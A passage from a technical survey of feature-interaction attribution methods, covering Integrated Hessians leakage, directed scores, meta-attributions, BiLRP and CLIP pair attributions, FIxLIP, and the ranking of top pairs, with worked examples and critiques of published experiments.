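Integrated Hessians assigns 4/9 to the sign alone, although the sign has no effect on an empty road. Baniecki and colleagues call this leakage because part of the interaction is counted in the individual terms.

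The 4/9 comes from applying Integrated Gradients twice. At position α on the line from the baseline to the input, the slope of f is 2α² with respect to the sign and 1 + α² with respect to the car. These average 2/3 and 4/3, so the sign gets two thirds of the interaction, and the car gets one third plus the 1 it contributes alone. The second application divides each share of the interaction in the same proportions. Of the sign's 2/3, 4/9 stays with the sign and 2/9 goes to the pair. Of the car's 1/3, 1/9 stays with the car and 2/9 goes to the pair. In total, 5/9 of the interaction leaks to the individual objects. The serial Shapley value halves the interaction each time, so half of it leaks.

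How much leaks depends on the shape of the function, so leakage can change how pairs rank. Integrated Hessians would give the pair a total of 1/2 if the interaction term were x₁·x₂, 4/9 if it were x₁·x₂², and about 1/3 if it were the sharp threshold max(0, sign + car − 1). All three terms have an interaction of 1 when we measure it by removing the objects. A ranking by Integrated Hessians would put a network's sharpest "both or nothing" rule below a gentler one of the same size.

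Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, extend the Möbius transform to continuous inputs and use it to split a function into the parts a measure should keep separate. Each group of inputs has its own part, called a synergy, and they show that only one such split exists under modest assumptions. In the example, x₁ is the car's synergy and x₁·x₂² is the pair's. A measure doesn't leak if it credits each single input's synergy to that input and each pair's synergy to that pair, as Shapley-Taylor does.

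The split also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an empty road, the sign has no effect by itself. If the baseline contains the car but not the sign, adding the sign raises the score from 1 to 2, so the sign has an effect of 1 by itself and there is no interaction.

### Which object depends on the other

Lerman and colleagues wrote that the meaning of the yield sign may depend on the car but not the other way round. Something like this is true in the example, because the sign affects the output only if there is a car, while the car affects it either way. But the interaction is symmetric: the car raises the sign's effect from 0 to 1, and the sign raises the car's effect from 1 to 2, so both changes are 1. The two changes would be equal for any four outputs, because they are the same difference of differences with the terms reordered.

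The sign and the car differ in how much of their effect depends on the other object. The sign's Shapley value of 0.5 comes entirely from the interaction, while only 0.5 of the car's 1.5 does. A symmetric pair score is therefore enough to describe this kind of dependence if we compare it with each object's own credit.

Taylor-CAM can score the two orders differently, but in the simpler formula any difference comes from the feature values that multiply the cross derivatives. In this example, the simpler formula gives 2 for both orders, while the full formula gives 4 and 2. The extra 2 is the second derivative of f with respect to the sign alone, so it is unrelated to the car's dependence on the sign. It also makes the car look more dependent than the sign, which is the opposite of what Lerman and colleagues intended.

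### Two earlier directed scores

Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, measure how much one input matters when another is present. For a given input j, they set the output to 0 for every subset without j and then compute Shapley values as usual. The score of i given j is

E(i given j) = Σ_S [ s!(d − s − 1)!/d! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

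where d is the number of inputs, s is the size of S, and the sum runs over the sets S that contain j but not i.

Masoomi and colleagues give the example of a review that reads "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful". The word "surprisingly" has no influence when "worst" is present, but "worst" keeps its influence when "surprisingly" is present, so they call "surprisingly" directionally redundant. "Worst" and "awful" each cancel the other's influence, which makes them mutually redundant.

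This idea suits questions about the closest object. In the earlier example with a green square, a near circle and a far square, the far square scores 0 given the near circle, while the near circle scores 1.5 given the far square. These scores show more clearly than a symmetric interaction would that the near object determines the answer. A score of 0 could also result from effects that cancel out across contexts, though that doesn't happen here.

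However, the score doesn't measure interaction. In the car and sign example, the score is 1 for the car given the sign and 0.5 for the sign given the car. If we delete the interaction from f and keep only the x₁ term, the scores fall to 0.5 and 0, but their difference is still 0.5. This holds in general because the output with both inputs present cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The difference therefore only compares what each input does without the other.

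Masoomi and colleagues tested redundancy by masking inputs. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, masking the redundant 77.7% of inputs left accuracy at 100%, while masking the other 22.3% reduced it to 13.4%. This is good evidence that the method finds inputs the network doesn't need. The result for CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, is much weaker because only 6.2% of inputs were redundant, so masking the others removed nearly the whole image. Accuracy was 94.6% without the redundant inputs and 15.0% without the others.

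In *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023) argue that symmetric scores miss cases where one word modifies another. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) argues similarly for asymmetric scores. But Lu, Ma and Zhang subtract the effect that i has without j, which gives the usual difference of differences. This is the same for i given j as for j given i, and so are the weights, so the exact scores must be equal in both directions.

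The published scores are nevertheless unequal. For the sentence "you might not buy the ideas", Lu and colleagues report 0.044 for the influence of "might" on "not" and 0.015 for the reverse. They attribute the difference to the words' meanings, but they estimated the scores from 500 random samples, and if their code follows the printed formula, the difference is sampling error.

Lu and colleagues' method still did well at finding important words. They turned the pair scores into a ranking of single words, removed the top 20% and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For the language model RoBERTa on short film reviews, it fell by 0.43 when they computed the scores with random text in place of missing words, against 0.13 for the best competing method. With padding symbols in place of missing words, it fell by only 0.17, so most of the advantage came from the choice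 of baseline. The test also evaluates only a ranking of single words, so it can't confirm a direction between the two words in a pair.

### Meta-attributions

Baniecki and colleagues define a directed score by asking how one input changes another input's attribution. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a method that scores single inputs, and choose the input i whose score we want to explain.
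2. Remove all the other inputs and compute the score of i. This is its individual term.
3. Put back a set S of the other inputs and compute the score of i again. Repeat this for every possible S.
4. For each other input j, average the change in the score of i when j joins a set, using Shapley weights.

Write φᵢ(S) for the attribution of i when only the inputs in S are present. The result is

φ(j→i) = Σ_S [ s!(d − s − 2)!/(d − 1)! ] · [ φᵢ(S and ij) − φᵢ(S and i) ]

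where S runs over the sets that contain neither i nor j. Since i is present throughout, its individual effect can't mix with the effect of j, which prevents the leakage seen in the serial methods.

With Integrated Gradients as the starting point, the car's attribution is 1 without the sign and 4/3 with it, so the sign adds 1/3 to it. The sign's attribution is 0 without the car and 2/3 with it, so the car adds 2/3 to it.

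The method could also start from Grad-CAM. For the network that multiplies a sign map's total by a car map's total, the heat on the sign is 1 with the car and 0 without it, so the car contributes 1 to the sign's heat. For the network that adds the totals, the heat is 1 in both cases, so the car contributes 0. This distinguishes two networks with identical heatmaps without requiring second derivatives. An empty region gets no credit, because removing it changes nothing. With six objects, 64 masked images would give exact scores for all 30 ordered pairs, but the scores would be subject to every problem of choosing a baseline.

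### What the theorems establish

Baniecki and colleagues prove that the attribution of input i equals its individual term plus the contributions of all the other inputs. In the Integrated Gradients example, the car's attribution is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3 and the sign's is 0 + 2/3 = 2/3. They also show that the Shapley interaction measures have this property when each object receives half the score of every pair it belongs to.

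The property helps keep track of credit, but it is weak evidence that a split is correct. Integrated Hessians satisfies it despite the leakage. The terms would add up even if the single-input scores were arbitrary numbers, because the steps from i alone to the full input always sum to the total change. When the scores come from gradient times input, the terms add up to attributions of 2 for the car and 2 for the sign, although the output rises by only 2 in total.

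Another theorem states that a pair's two meta-attributions add up to its Shapley-Taylor score when they start from Shapley values. The proof shows that each is exactly half of that score, so the two directions never differ in this version. Any difference has to come from the gradients or attention weights of the starting method.

Such a difference may not be the dependence the viewer has in mind. Replacing x₁·x₂² with x₁·x₂ leaves the network's score the same for every combination of car and sign, present or absent, but it changes the Integrated Gradients meta-attributions from 1/3 and 2/3 to 1/2 and 1/2. They change because the two networks respond differently to a half-present sign, which has little to do with whether a sign means more when a car is passing.

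A small transformer that Baniecki and colleagues trained on addition and subtraction gives a similar result. Subtracting −5 adds 5 to the answer. Knowing only the minus sign or only the −5 doesn't change the expected answer, assuming that plus and minus are equally common and the numbers average zero. So for a network that calculates correctly, the interaction is 5, and the Shapley version would give 2.5 in each direction. Baniecki and colleagues also started from AttnLRP, which traces an output back through a transformer's layers. The minus sign then contributed 5.38 to the score of −5, while −5 contributed −1.95 to the score of the minus sign. Both results are valid decompositions, and the axioms don't determine which is closer to the network's computation. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that no method satisfies all the axioms in the literature, and conclude that the choice of method has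 to depend on the purpose of the explanation.

### Experiments

The largest experiment used vision-language encoders, which score how well an image and a text match. Baniecki and colleagues combined four photographs into a grid and wrote a text naming one to four of the objects. They then measured how much of the explanation linked each word to the correct photograph, where 0.25 is chance. The table shows the results for the encoder CLIP. FIxLIP and exCLIP are existing pair methods.

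| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Meta-attributions from attention | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Meta-attributions from Grad-ECLIP | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| FIxLIP | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| exCLIP | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The rise from 0.25 to 0.90 is measured against a single heatmap, which has to use the same heat for every word and so can't beat chance when the text names all four objects. The comparison with other pair methods is fairer. Meta-attributions from attention score higher than those methods by 0.04 or more with four objects, while those from Grad-ECLIP score slightly lower than exCLIP with two or more. Both versions were much faster than FIxLIP and exCLIP. Changing how the words were removed changed the scores by at most 0.05.

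Baniecki and colleagues tested meta-attributions on the language model Gemma 3, using 21 prompts in which they had labelled interacting words, such as "vegan" and "honey butter". Meta-attributions recovered more of these pairs than AttnLRP did. The AttnLRP baseline scored a pair by adding the two words' signed attributions, so it gave low ranks to pairs whose attributions had opposite signs. For meta-attributions, they used the larger of the two directions, so the experiment didn't test whether the direction was correct. They describe it as a qualitative showcase.

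They also applied the idea to an image generator, using ConceptAttention, which maps which parts of a generated image belong to which word. On Pascal VOC images with several concepts, the share of correctly labelled pixels rose from 61.2% to 80.3%. On MS COCO, it rose from 57.2% to 70.6%. These gains came from averaging each concept's map over different sets of other concepts, not from the directed scores between concepts. The new version also averages over layers before the softmax rather than after, which may account for part of the improvement.

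## Pairs that span two images, or an image and a text

The vision-language encoders in the four-photograph experiment output a similarity score between an image and a text. Other encoders compare two images or two texts. Each model turns both inputs into vectors, called embeddings, and computes the score from both. A natural explanation of such a score is a list of pairs with one member in each input.

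### Why a similarity splits into pairs

The score is usually a dot product:

s(a, b) = Σₖ gₖ(a) · hₖ(b)

Here g and h are the two encoders, and k runs over the dimensions of the embeddings.

Suppose an image has a dog patch and a cat patch, a text has the words "dog" and "cat", and each embedding is the sum of the vectors of its parts. In one model, the dog patch and "dog" both have the vector (1, 0), and the cat patch and "cat" both have (0, 1). Both embeddings are (1, 1), so the similarity is 2. Multiplying out the sums gives one term for each patch and word:

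| | "dog" | "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog patch | 1 | 0 |
| Cat patch | 0 | 1 |

A second model swaps the vectors of the two words, so "dog" matches the cat. The similarity is still 2, but each 1 now comes from a wrong pair. Scores for single parts can't reveal this mistake, because removing any patch or word lowers the similarity by 1 in both models.

*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same kind of split for linear encoders. Real encoders are nonlinear, so its method, BiLRP, first has to divide the value of each embedding dimension among the parts of the input.

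### BiLRP

BiLRP uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a unit's value among the units that fed it, layer by layer, as GNN-LRP does for graphs. It has three steps:

1. Run LRP on the first image once for each embedding dimension. Each run gives every pixel a share of that dimension's value.
2. Do the same for the second image.
3. For each dimension, multiply every share in the first image by every share in the second, which is called an outer product. Add up the results over the dimensions.

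The score of pixel i in one image and pixel i′ in the other is therefore

R(i, i′) = Σₘ Rᵢₘ · R′ᵢ′ₘ

Explaining the similarity of two 100-dimensional embeddings takes 200 runs of LRP, far less work than tracing every pair of neurons through the network. If the network has no constant terms, the pair scores add up to the similarity.

The rule for dividing the shares has a parameter, γ, that gives extra weight to positive connections. When γ = 0, BiLRP reduces to multiplying the cross derivative by the two inputs.

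Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a problem with known pairs by training a small network to count the matches between two sequences of six digits. A correct explanation links the matching digits, and BiLRP came closest to this with γ = 0.09. The version with γ = 0 also did well but added some spurious negative scores, while the squared cross derivative without the inputs did poorly. For most real similarity models, nobody knows the right pairs, so this kind of comparison can't guide the choice of γ.

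On photographs, BiLRP exposed several flaws in similarities computed from the last feature layer of VGG-16. It matched a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head, and it attributed another similarity to a small white calf instead of the two large animals. Nearby video frames were four times as similar as the average pair of frames, which suggested that the layer could recognise a scene despite movement. But BiLRP traced part of this similarity to a static corner flag behind a footballer and, in another video, to a small red object in the grass.

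Eberle and colleagues tested a prediction based on one of these explanations. On faces, the pairs from the last layer concentrated on the eyes or nose, while those from a middle layer covered more of the face. This suggested that the last layer had lost information needed to tell people apart. On a dataset with 605 people, a simple classifier identified 62% of the faces from the middle layer but only 19% from the last one.

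Eberle and colleagues also applied BiLRP to numerical tables in astronomy textbooks from the 15th to the 17th century. Historians want to know which books share tables, but labelling similar tables by hand is slow. The team built a network that detects single digits, combines neighbouring digits into two-digit strings, and counts how often each of the 100 possible strings occurs. The similarity of two tables is the dot product of their counts.

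BiLRP showed that this network matched the correct digits in two tables with identical content, even when the digits were at different positions on the page. VGG-16 didn't distinguish between different pairs of digits, and part of its similarity came from the table borders. Eberle and colleagues stress that they needed only one pair of tables to see this. However, one pair can't show how often either network makes mistakes. The digit network discards the strings' positions, so reordering the rows wouldn't change the similarity.

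### How much freedom the rules leave

BiLRP's rules come from Deep Taylor Decomposition, a theory that approximates each layer around a reference input called a root point. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object that the user can choose the root points almost freely. If the root points stay fixed when a layer's input changes slightly, the theory gives little more than gradient times input. If they move with the input, their movement enters the formula, and the user can justify any explanation by choosing suitable root points.

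For a ReLU network, the approximation also requires the root point and the input to lie in the same linear piece. Sixt and Landgraf checked this in a small network with random weights. With γ = 1, only 39% of the root points had the same slope as the input.

Sixt and colleagues had shown earlier that the z⁺ rule, which passes relevance only through positive connections, gives heatmaps that hardly depend on a network's deeper layers. Arras, Osman and Samek, who created CLEVR-XAI, found that the same rule highlighted the right objects on CLEVR. They replied that the problem might become serious only in networks with very many layers.

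Sixt and Landgraf then trained a Relation Network on CLEVR to 93.47% accuracy and compared 1,000 heatmaps. Heatmaps explaining a wrong answer looked the same as those explaining the right one. Changing the question did change the heatmap, probably because g receives the question together with every pair of regions. The rule can therefore highlight the right object even though its heatmap doesn't depend on the answer.

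The same failure would make BiLRP's pairs useless. If every embedding dimension gave the same heatmap up to a constant factor, R(i, i′) would be a product of two single-pixel scores, as happens to Taylor-CAM when all the curvature comes from the softmax. But z⁺ is the limit of very large γ, and Eberle and colleagues used values of at most 0.5. In the digit test, BiLRP also linked several different digits, each to its own match, which a product of two heatmaps couldn't do. The objection undermines the theoretical case for BiLRP, but the digit test is still good evidence for the method on small networks.

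### Pair attributions for CLIP

CLIP is a widely used model with one encoder for images and another for text. Its training gives matching images and captions similar embeddings. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, explain its scores by extending Integrated Gradients. They begin with a difference of differences that treats the whole image a and the whole caption b as two inputs:

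s(a, b) − s(r, b) − s(a, t) + s(r, t)

The baselines are a black image r and a row of padding tokens t. This expression equals an integral of cross derivatives, each with respect to one image feature and one text feature. Because the encoders run separately, a cross derivative is a sum of products of first derivatives:

∂²s/∂aᵢ∂bⱼ = Σₖ ∂gₖ/∂aᵢ · ∂hₖ/∂bⱼ

This avoids the problem that ReLU networks cause for Taylor-CAM, since their first derivatives are generally not zero. The integral also splits into an image part and a text part, which gives the pair score

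Aᵢⱼ = Σₖ (aᵢ − rᵢ) Jₖᵢ · (bⱼ − tⱼ) J′ₖⱼ

Jₖᵢ is the average slope of gₖ with respect to feature i on the line from the black image to the real one, and J′ₖⱼ is the equivalent for the text. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that BiLRP also multiplies two such matrices but computes their entries with propagation rules. The scores Aᵢⱼ add up to the difference of differences, apart from numerical error. They approximate the similarity only if every pair that includes a baseline has a similarity close to zero.

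Moeller and colleagues usually apply the method to the second-to-last layer of each encoder and add up the scores within each patch and word. By that layer, the vector for a patch also contains information from other patches, so the evidence behind a patch's high score may have come from elsewhere in the image.

They tested whether the scores for a word such as "clock" fall inside the annotated box around the clock. The table gives results in percent for OpenAI's original CLIP on two collections of captioned photographs. Like Taylor-CAM, Interaction-CAM is a second-order version of Grad-CAM. InteractionLIME fits a simpler model to CLIP's outputs.

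| Method | COCO, top patch in box | COCO, median share in box | Flickr30k, top patch in box | Flickr30k, median share in box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moeller and colleagues | 79.0 | 72.3 | 72.1 | 64.4 |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6 | 38.6 | 51.4 | 33.5 |
| Multiplying hidden vectors | 38.1 | 29.8 | 37.4 | 29.5 |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9 | 27.9 | 33.1 | 25.8 |

Removing patches in order of their scores gave an area under the similarity curve of 16.33, against 20.47 for a random order (lower is better). Interaction-CAM scored 21.04, slightly worse than random.

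CLIP often matches words to the right objects. In COCO images with two annotated objects, the score between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases. The score between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6% of cases, so a mismatch often lowers the similarity. When Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in each of 100 COCO captions with a plausible wrong one, both the similarity and the score for that object's box fell in 95.2% of cases.

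The matching was much worse for some objects. In a version of CLIP trained on the LAION dataset, on average 92% of the positive score for "sheep" fell inside the box, but only 7% for "snowboard". Further training on COCO captions, without boxes, raised the share of top patches inside the box from 63.3% to 83.2%. About half of the worst failures came from scenes such as bathrooms and baseball fields, where the same objects usually appear together.

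### FIxLIP

*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIxLIP, which uses masking instead of derivatives. It hides random sets of image patches and words and records the similarity each time. It then fits a term for each patch or word and for each pair, as Faith-Shap does, but weights the masked inputs differently. Each patch or word stays visible with probability p, independently of the others, so at p = 0.7 most inputs to the encoders are largely intact.

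Running the two encoders independently also saves computation, since 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked texts need only 2,000 encoder runs to give similarities for a million image-text pairs. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the same approach to a biomedical encoder.

FIxLIP can also score pairs within the image or within the text. An image with 196 patches and a text with 30 tokens give 25,425 pairs. To reduce this number, Baniecki and colleagues either consider only the 72 patches and tokens with the largest individual scores or fit only the patch-token pairs. The first shortcut has the same weakness as Dhamdhere and colleagues' preselection of inputs, and the second discards every pair of objects within the image.

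In an earlier version of the four-photograph test, with all four objects named, Moeller and colleagues' method (called exCLIP in the later comparison) scored 0.92, FIxLIP with p = 0.7 scored 0.85, and Shapley values for single parts scored 0.37.

The order was different when the explanations had to rank masked inputs by their similarity. FIxLIP did best, while the correlation for the other methods was only about 0.5. The test favours FIxLIP, which fits its scores to masked inputs of this kind. But Moeller and colleagues' method also has no terms for single parts or for pairs within one input, which Baniecki and colleagues plausibly give as a reason it does poorly on insertion and deletion tests. A method can therefore show well which word matches which object without predicting how the similarity changes when parts are missing.

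FIxLIP also revealed a correct match made for the wrong reason, in which the strongest pair linked the text token "doll" to an image patch containing the printed word "dollar".

### Synergy and redundancy

A piano on a film poster and the word "piano" in the plot summary can both suggest that the film is about music. If the model needs both, they are synergistic, and if either is enough, they are redundant. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, built a network called FL-I2MoE with a separate part, or expert, for each case. Other experts handle evidence from one input alone. Training encourages the experts to specialize this way but doesn't guarantee it.

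Their search for pairs has three steps:

1. Score every patch and word for one expert, using its attention weights and gradients.
2. Keep the top 10% of patches and the top 10% of words, and pair every patch with every word. One analysis uses the top 30% instead.
3. Hide each member of a pair alone and both together, in a few random contexts, and average the results.

For the synergy expert, the pair score is an estimate of the Shapley interaction index. A negative index can mean either redundancy or conflict, so the redundancy expert needs a different score. Let u and v be the rises in the output from adding each part alone, and w the rise from adding both. The score is

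max(0, min(w, max(u, v))) / (1 + |w − max(u, v)|)

with the numerator and the absolute difference each averaged over contexts. The table gives three examples with a single context.

| | First alone | Second alone | Both | Interaction | Redundancy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| They conflict | 2 | 2 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Only the first matters | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

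The score separates redundancy from conflict, but it gives the same value to a redundant pair and to a pair in which one part has no effect. A high score therefore doesn't show that the second part could replace the first.

Kim and colleagues tested the rankings by hiding 5% of the candidate pairs. On film posters and plot summaries, the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, was 0.679 with nothing hidden. For the synergy expert, it fell to 0.570 with random pairs hidden and to 0.560 with the top-ranked pairs hidden. For the redundancy expert, the scores were 0.614 and 0.593. Kim and colleagues write that hiding the top-ranked pairs lowered performance more on all three datasets, but on tweets with images, the synergy expert's accuracy was slightly higher with the top-ranked pairs hidden (0.6798) than with random pairs hidden (0.6796).

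Even where hiding the top-ranked pairs did more damage, the reason may be that their members matter individually. Kim and colleagues found that more important patches and words also formed higher-scoring pairs, and this may hold within the top 10% too. A better test would compare the damage from hiding both members of a pair with the sum of the damage from hiding each one alone.

### Matching words to objects without relating them

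When a model must decide whether two inputs match, pairs across the inputs describe the comparison it has to make. For the astronomical tables, these pairs showed whether a network compared digits or borders. They do not directly describe relations between two objects in the same image.

Suppose a model is given a photograph with the caption "a dog to the left of a cat" and correctly matches "dog" to the dog and "cat" to the cat. If the other words have no effect, the model gives the photograph and its mirror image the same score, with the same strong pairs, so it doesn't use the relation. A strong pair between "left" and the dog wouldn't show that the model uses the relation either, because the model may only be detecting that the dog is in the left half of the image.

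The relation involves at least three parts: the dog, the cat and the word "left". Suppose a model adds 1 to the similarity only if all three are visible. FIxLIP has no term for three parts, so with p = 0.7, an exact fit gives 0.7 to each of the three pairs. A model that adds 0.7 for each pair would get the same pair scores. BiLRP and Moeller and colleagues' method have no term for the dog and the cat together, so any effect they have on each other inside the image encoder is hidden in their separate scores with the words. Meta-attributions can score two words in a caption, such as "black" and "dog", by how one changes the other's heatmap, but they don't score pairs of objects in the image.

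The tests of these methods mostly check whether words match objects. Moeller and colleagues' altered captions replace one object with another and leave the relation unchanged. Baniecki and colleagues cite earlier evidence that vision-language models fail on questions about directions because of weaknesses in CLIP, but their pointing game only tests matching. A simple test of the relation would be to swap the objects in the caption, giving "a cat to the left of a dog", which contains the same words. If the similarity stays the same, the model isn't using the relation, even if the pairs are strong.

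## From pair scores to a short list of top pairs

Most of these methods score every pair, but a person usually sees only the top few. Six objects make 15 pairs, few enough to read through. Lerman and colleagues explained a Relation Network with 25 regions, which make 300 pairs if order is ignored and no region is paired with itself. In their user study, people saw four of these pairs. Reducing 300 scores to four pairs takes several steps, and almost every step can change which pair ranks first.

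### Self-pairs and directions

Taylor-CAM sets each region's score with itself to zero, since a region paired with itself can't describe a comparison between two objects. But an object on the border between two regions appears in both, so it can still form a pair with itself. Lerman and colleagues found that many top pairs were adjacent regions that shared an object in this way. They reduced the problem by adding another small network to the model being explained, which processes each region together with the question before g receives the pair. They report that this also improved accuracy.

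Removing all pairs of neighbouring cells could remove the pair we are looking for, although it would be simpler. In a 75 by 75 pixel image, each cell of a 5 by 5 grid corresponds to a square about 15 pixels wide. In the example at the start, the orange circle is 13 pixels from the green square, so they are in neighbouring cells or in the same one. If they share a cell, setting self-pairs to zero has already removed their pair.

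The next step combines each pair's scores in the two directions. Lerman and colleagues square the scores and also add Sᵢⱼ to Sⱼᵢ, but it isn't clear which they do first. The order matters because Sᵢⱼ and Sⱼᵢ can have opposite signs when regions have several features.

| | Scores in the two directions | Add, then square | Square, then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 3 and −3 | 0 | 18 |
| Pair B | 2 and 2 | 16 | 8 |

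### What squaring hides

Lerman and colleagues keep the sign of the pair scores when there are only two possible answers. With more answers, as in Sort-of-CLEVR, they square the scores for the chosen answer.

Squaring pair scores can make evidence against an answer look like the main reason for it. Suppose no object has any effect alone, and three pairs change the logit of "circle". The green square paired with the orange circle adds 3, the green square paired with the yellow circle adds 2, and the green square paired with the blue square subtracts 4. The logit is 1 and all other answers have a logit of 0, so the network answers "circle". The squared scores are 9, 4 and 16, so the pair with the blue square ranks first even though it lowered the logit of "circle".

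Ranking the signed scores from highest to lowest has the opposite problem, because it puts the −4 last, behind every pair that scored 0. Ranking by absolute value and printing the sign is better. However, two objects with a negative interaction may still both favour the answer, as the two 7s do in MoXI's digit images.

### From cells to objects

After the two directions are added, every pair appears in the table twice, so one copy must be removed. Lerman and colleagues set "redundant grid cells" to zero, probably meaning these copies.

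Duplicates also arise because objects cover several cells. If two objects cover four cells each, 16 cell pairs link them, and these can take all four places on the list. Taylor-CAM draws a box for each cell, and the viewer has to match boxes to objects. With a mask for each object, we can instead combine the 16 scores into one. The table shows four ways of combining the scores for two object pairs.

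| | Scores of the 16 cell pairs | Maximum | Sum | Mean | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | One 5, fifteen 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.31 | 25 |
| Pair B | Sixteen 1 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |

A ranks first by maximum and B by sum, but squaring the scores before adding them puts A first again. The sum favours large objects because they have more cell pairs. The mean corrects for size but lowers the score of an object whose outer cells contain little of it. The maximum depends on a single cell pair. The sum is the natural choice for Integrated Hessians because it preserves completeness, but there is no such reason to prefer one option for Taylor-CAM's scores. Removing whole objects avoids the problem because it gives one score per object pair directly.

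### Ranking and cutting

Some methods rescale the scores before ranking them. Gao and Sun (2026) studied this for models of tabular data in *Beyond Interaction Scores*. Friedman's H², an established measure, divides the size of an interaction by all the variation that the two inputs produce, including their separate effects. An interaction of 1 out of a total of 2 therefore scores 0.5 and ranks above an interaction of 4 out of 100, which scores 0.04. When Gao and Sun dropped the division, the share of true interactions that appeared among the top 15 rose from 0.48 to 0.88 on the same models. For a closest-object question, the division could lower the right pair's rank because the near circle also has a strong effect of its own.

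The number of pairs to show, k, is usually set by convention. Taylor-CAM's pictures show four pairs. H-Sets returns five sets, following earlier work. When Mehrotra and colleagues varied the number of sets from one to nine, the ROAD score changed by at most 0.02 on each of the four ImageNet networks, so it can't be used to choose how many to show.

Counting questions show why a fixed k can mislead. A network that compares pairs has to compare the green object with all five others to count how many share its shape. If every match scores 1 and every mismatch scores 0, a list of the top four pairs looks the same whether there are four matches or five, although the answers differ.

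A top-k list has k entries even when no pairs are worth reporting. Lerman and colleagues trained a network on a toy driving task with rectangles as cars and a red triangle as the yield sign. When the right answer was "go", the scores were usually all zero or linked only adjacent regions, but a top-four list would still contain four pairs. Gao and Sun's method, LENS, can return an empty list. It keeps a pair only if a second model, trained on separate data, reproduces the interaction at a meaningful strength. One requirement is that the strength be at least 2% of the spread of the predictions.

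### Growing larger groups from strong pairs

A grid of 196 patches has 19,110 pairs and over a million groups of three. When there are too many groups to score, the search for larger groups usually starts from smaller ones already found. T-NID scores every pair but extends only the ten strongest to groups of three, then extends the ten strongest of those, and so on up to groups of five. With 25 inputs, it would score at most 230 groups of three instead of all 2,300.

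T-NID and H-Sets both justify starting the search from strong pairs with the rule that a group can interact only if all the smaller groups inside it interact too. The rule holds for a function as a whole but can fail at a single input. For F = x₁·x₂·x₃, the cross derivative for x₁ and x₂ is x₃, and the other pairs follow the same pattern. When all three inputs are 0, every pair therefore scores 0, while the third derivative, which measures the three-way interaction, is 1. A search that starts from strong pairs would then miss the group.

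The rule also fails in reverse, because three variables can interact in every pair without having a three-way interaction, as in x₁·x₂ + x₂·x₃ + x₁·x₃. H-Sets merges pixels connected by strongly interacting pairs but never tests whether the whole set interacts, so a set may be linked only by a chain of pairwise interactions.

Lerman and colleagues' tests don't show how many groups T-NID misses. For groups of three or more, they evaluated T-NID and NID only on groups that at least one of the two had found, so a group that both missed didn't count against either.

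### Preselecting single objects

Another shortcut is to discard objects before scoring any pairs, as Kim and colleagues do when they pair only the top 10% of patches and words. This relies on an assumption statisticians call heredity. *Interaction Pursuit with Feature Screening and Selection* (Fan, Kong and colleagues, 2016) explains that strong heredity means two variables interact only if both also matter individually, while weak heredity means at least one of them does. Kim and colleagues' method assumes strong heredity, but H-Sets assumes only weak heredity because it selects just the first pixel of each set by its individual score.

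Suppose a scene contains a sign, a car, a tree and a house. One network gives a score of 1 if the sign and the car are both present, and another gives 1 if exactly one of them is. In both networks, the tree and the house each add 0.1.

| | Needs both | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the sign or the car on an empty scene | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the sign or the car | 0.5 | 0 |
| Either score for the tree or the house | 0.1 | 0.1 |
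| Interaction of the sign and the car | 1 | −2 |

If we keep the two objects with the largest effects on an empty scene, we choose the tree and the house in the first network and miss the only pair that interacts. Choosing by Shapley value finds that pair but misses the one in the second network, where the sign raises the score without the car and lowers it with the car, so the two effects cancel.

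Fan and colleagues describe the same failure in a regression where Y is X₁·X₂ plus noise. If the variables are normal with mean zero, neither X₁ nor X₂ is correlated with Y. They solve this by correlating the square of each variable with the square of Y. For independent variables, this correlation is positive for every variable that affects Y, whether alone or in a pair.

We can do something similar for objects by averaging the square of an object's effect over all contexts, instead of the effect itself. The sign and the car then each get 0.5 in the first network and 1 in the second, while the tree and the house each get 0.01. Up to a constant factor, this average is the influence score, one of the measures listed in *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). We still need only one score per object, not one per pair.

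It is unclear how often heredity fails in real networks. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They removed one member from each of the strongest terms in the model's output and found that the remaining term was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time. However, this measure includes single-input terms and a constant term, which pass easily. In the paper's worked example, the measure is 7/8 even though the list of strongest terms contains only one pair and just one of that pair's two members. Many pairs could therefore violate strong heredity even when the figure is above 80%.

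Kim and colleagues found a link between individual scores and interactions, but they checked it only within the top 30% of patches and words. This doesn't settle the question, because a preselection would do the most damage in the remaining 70%.

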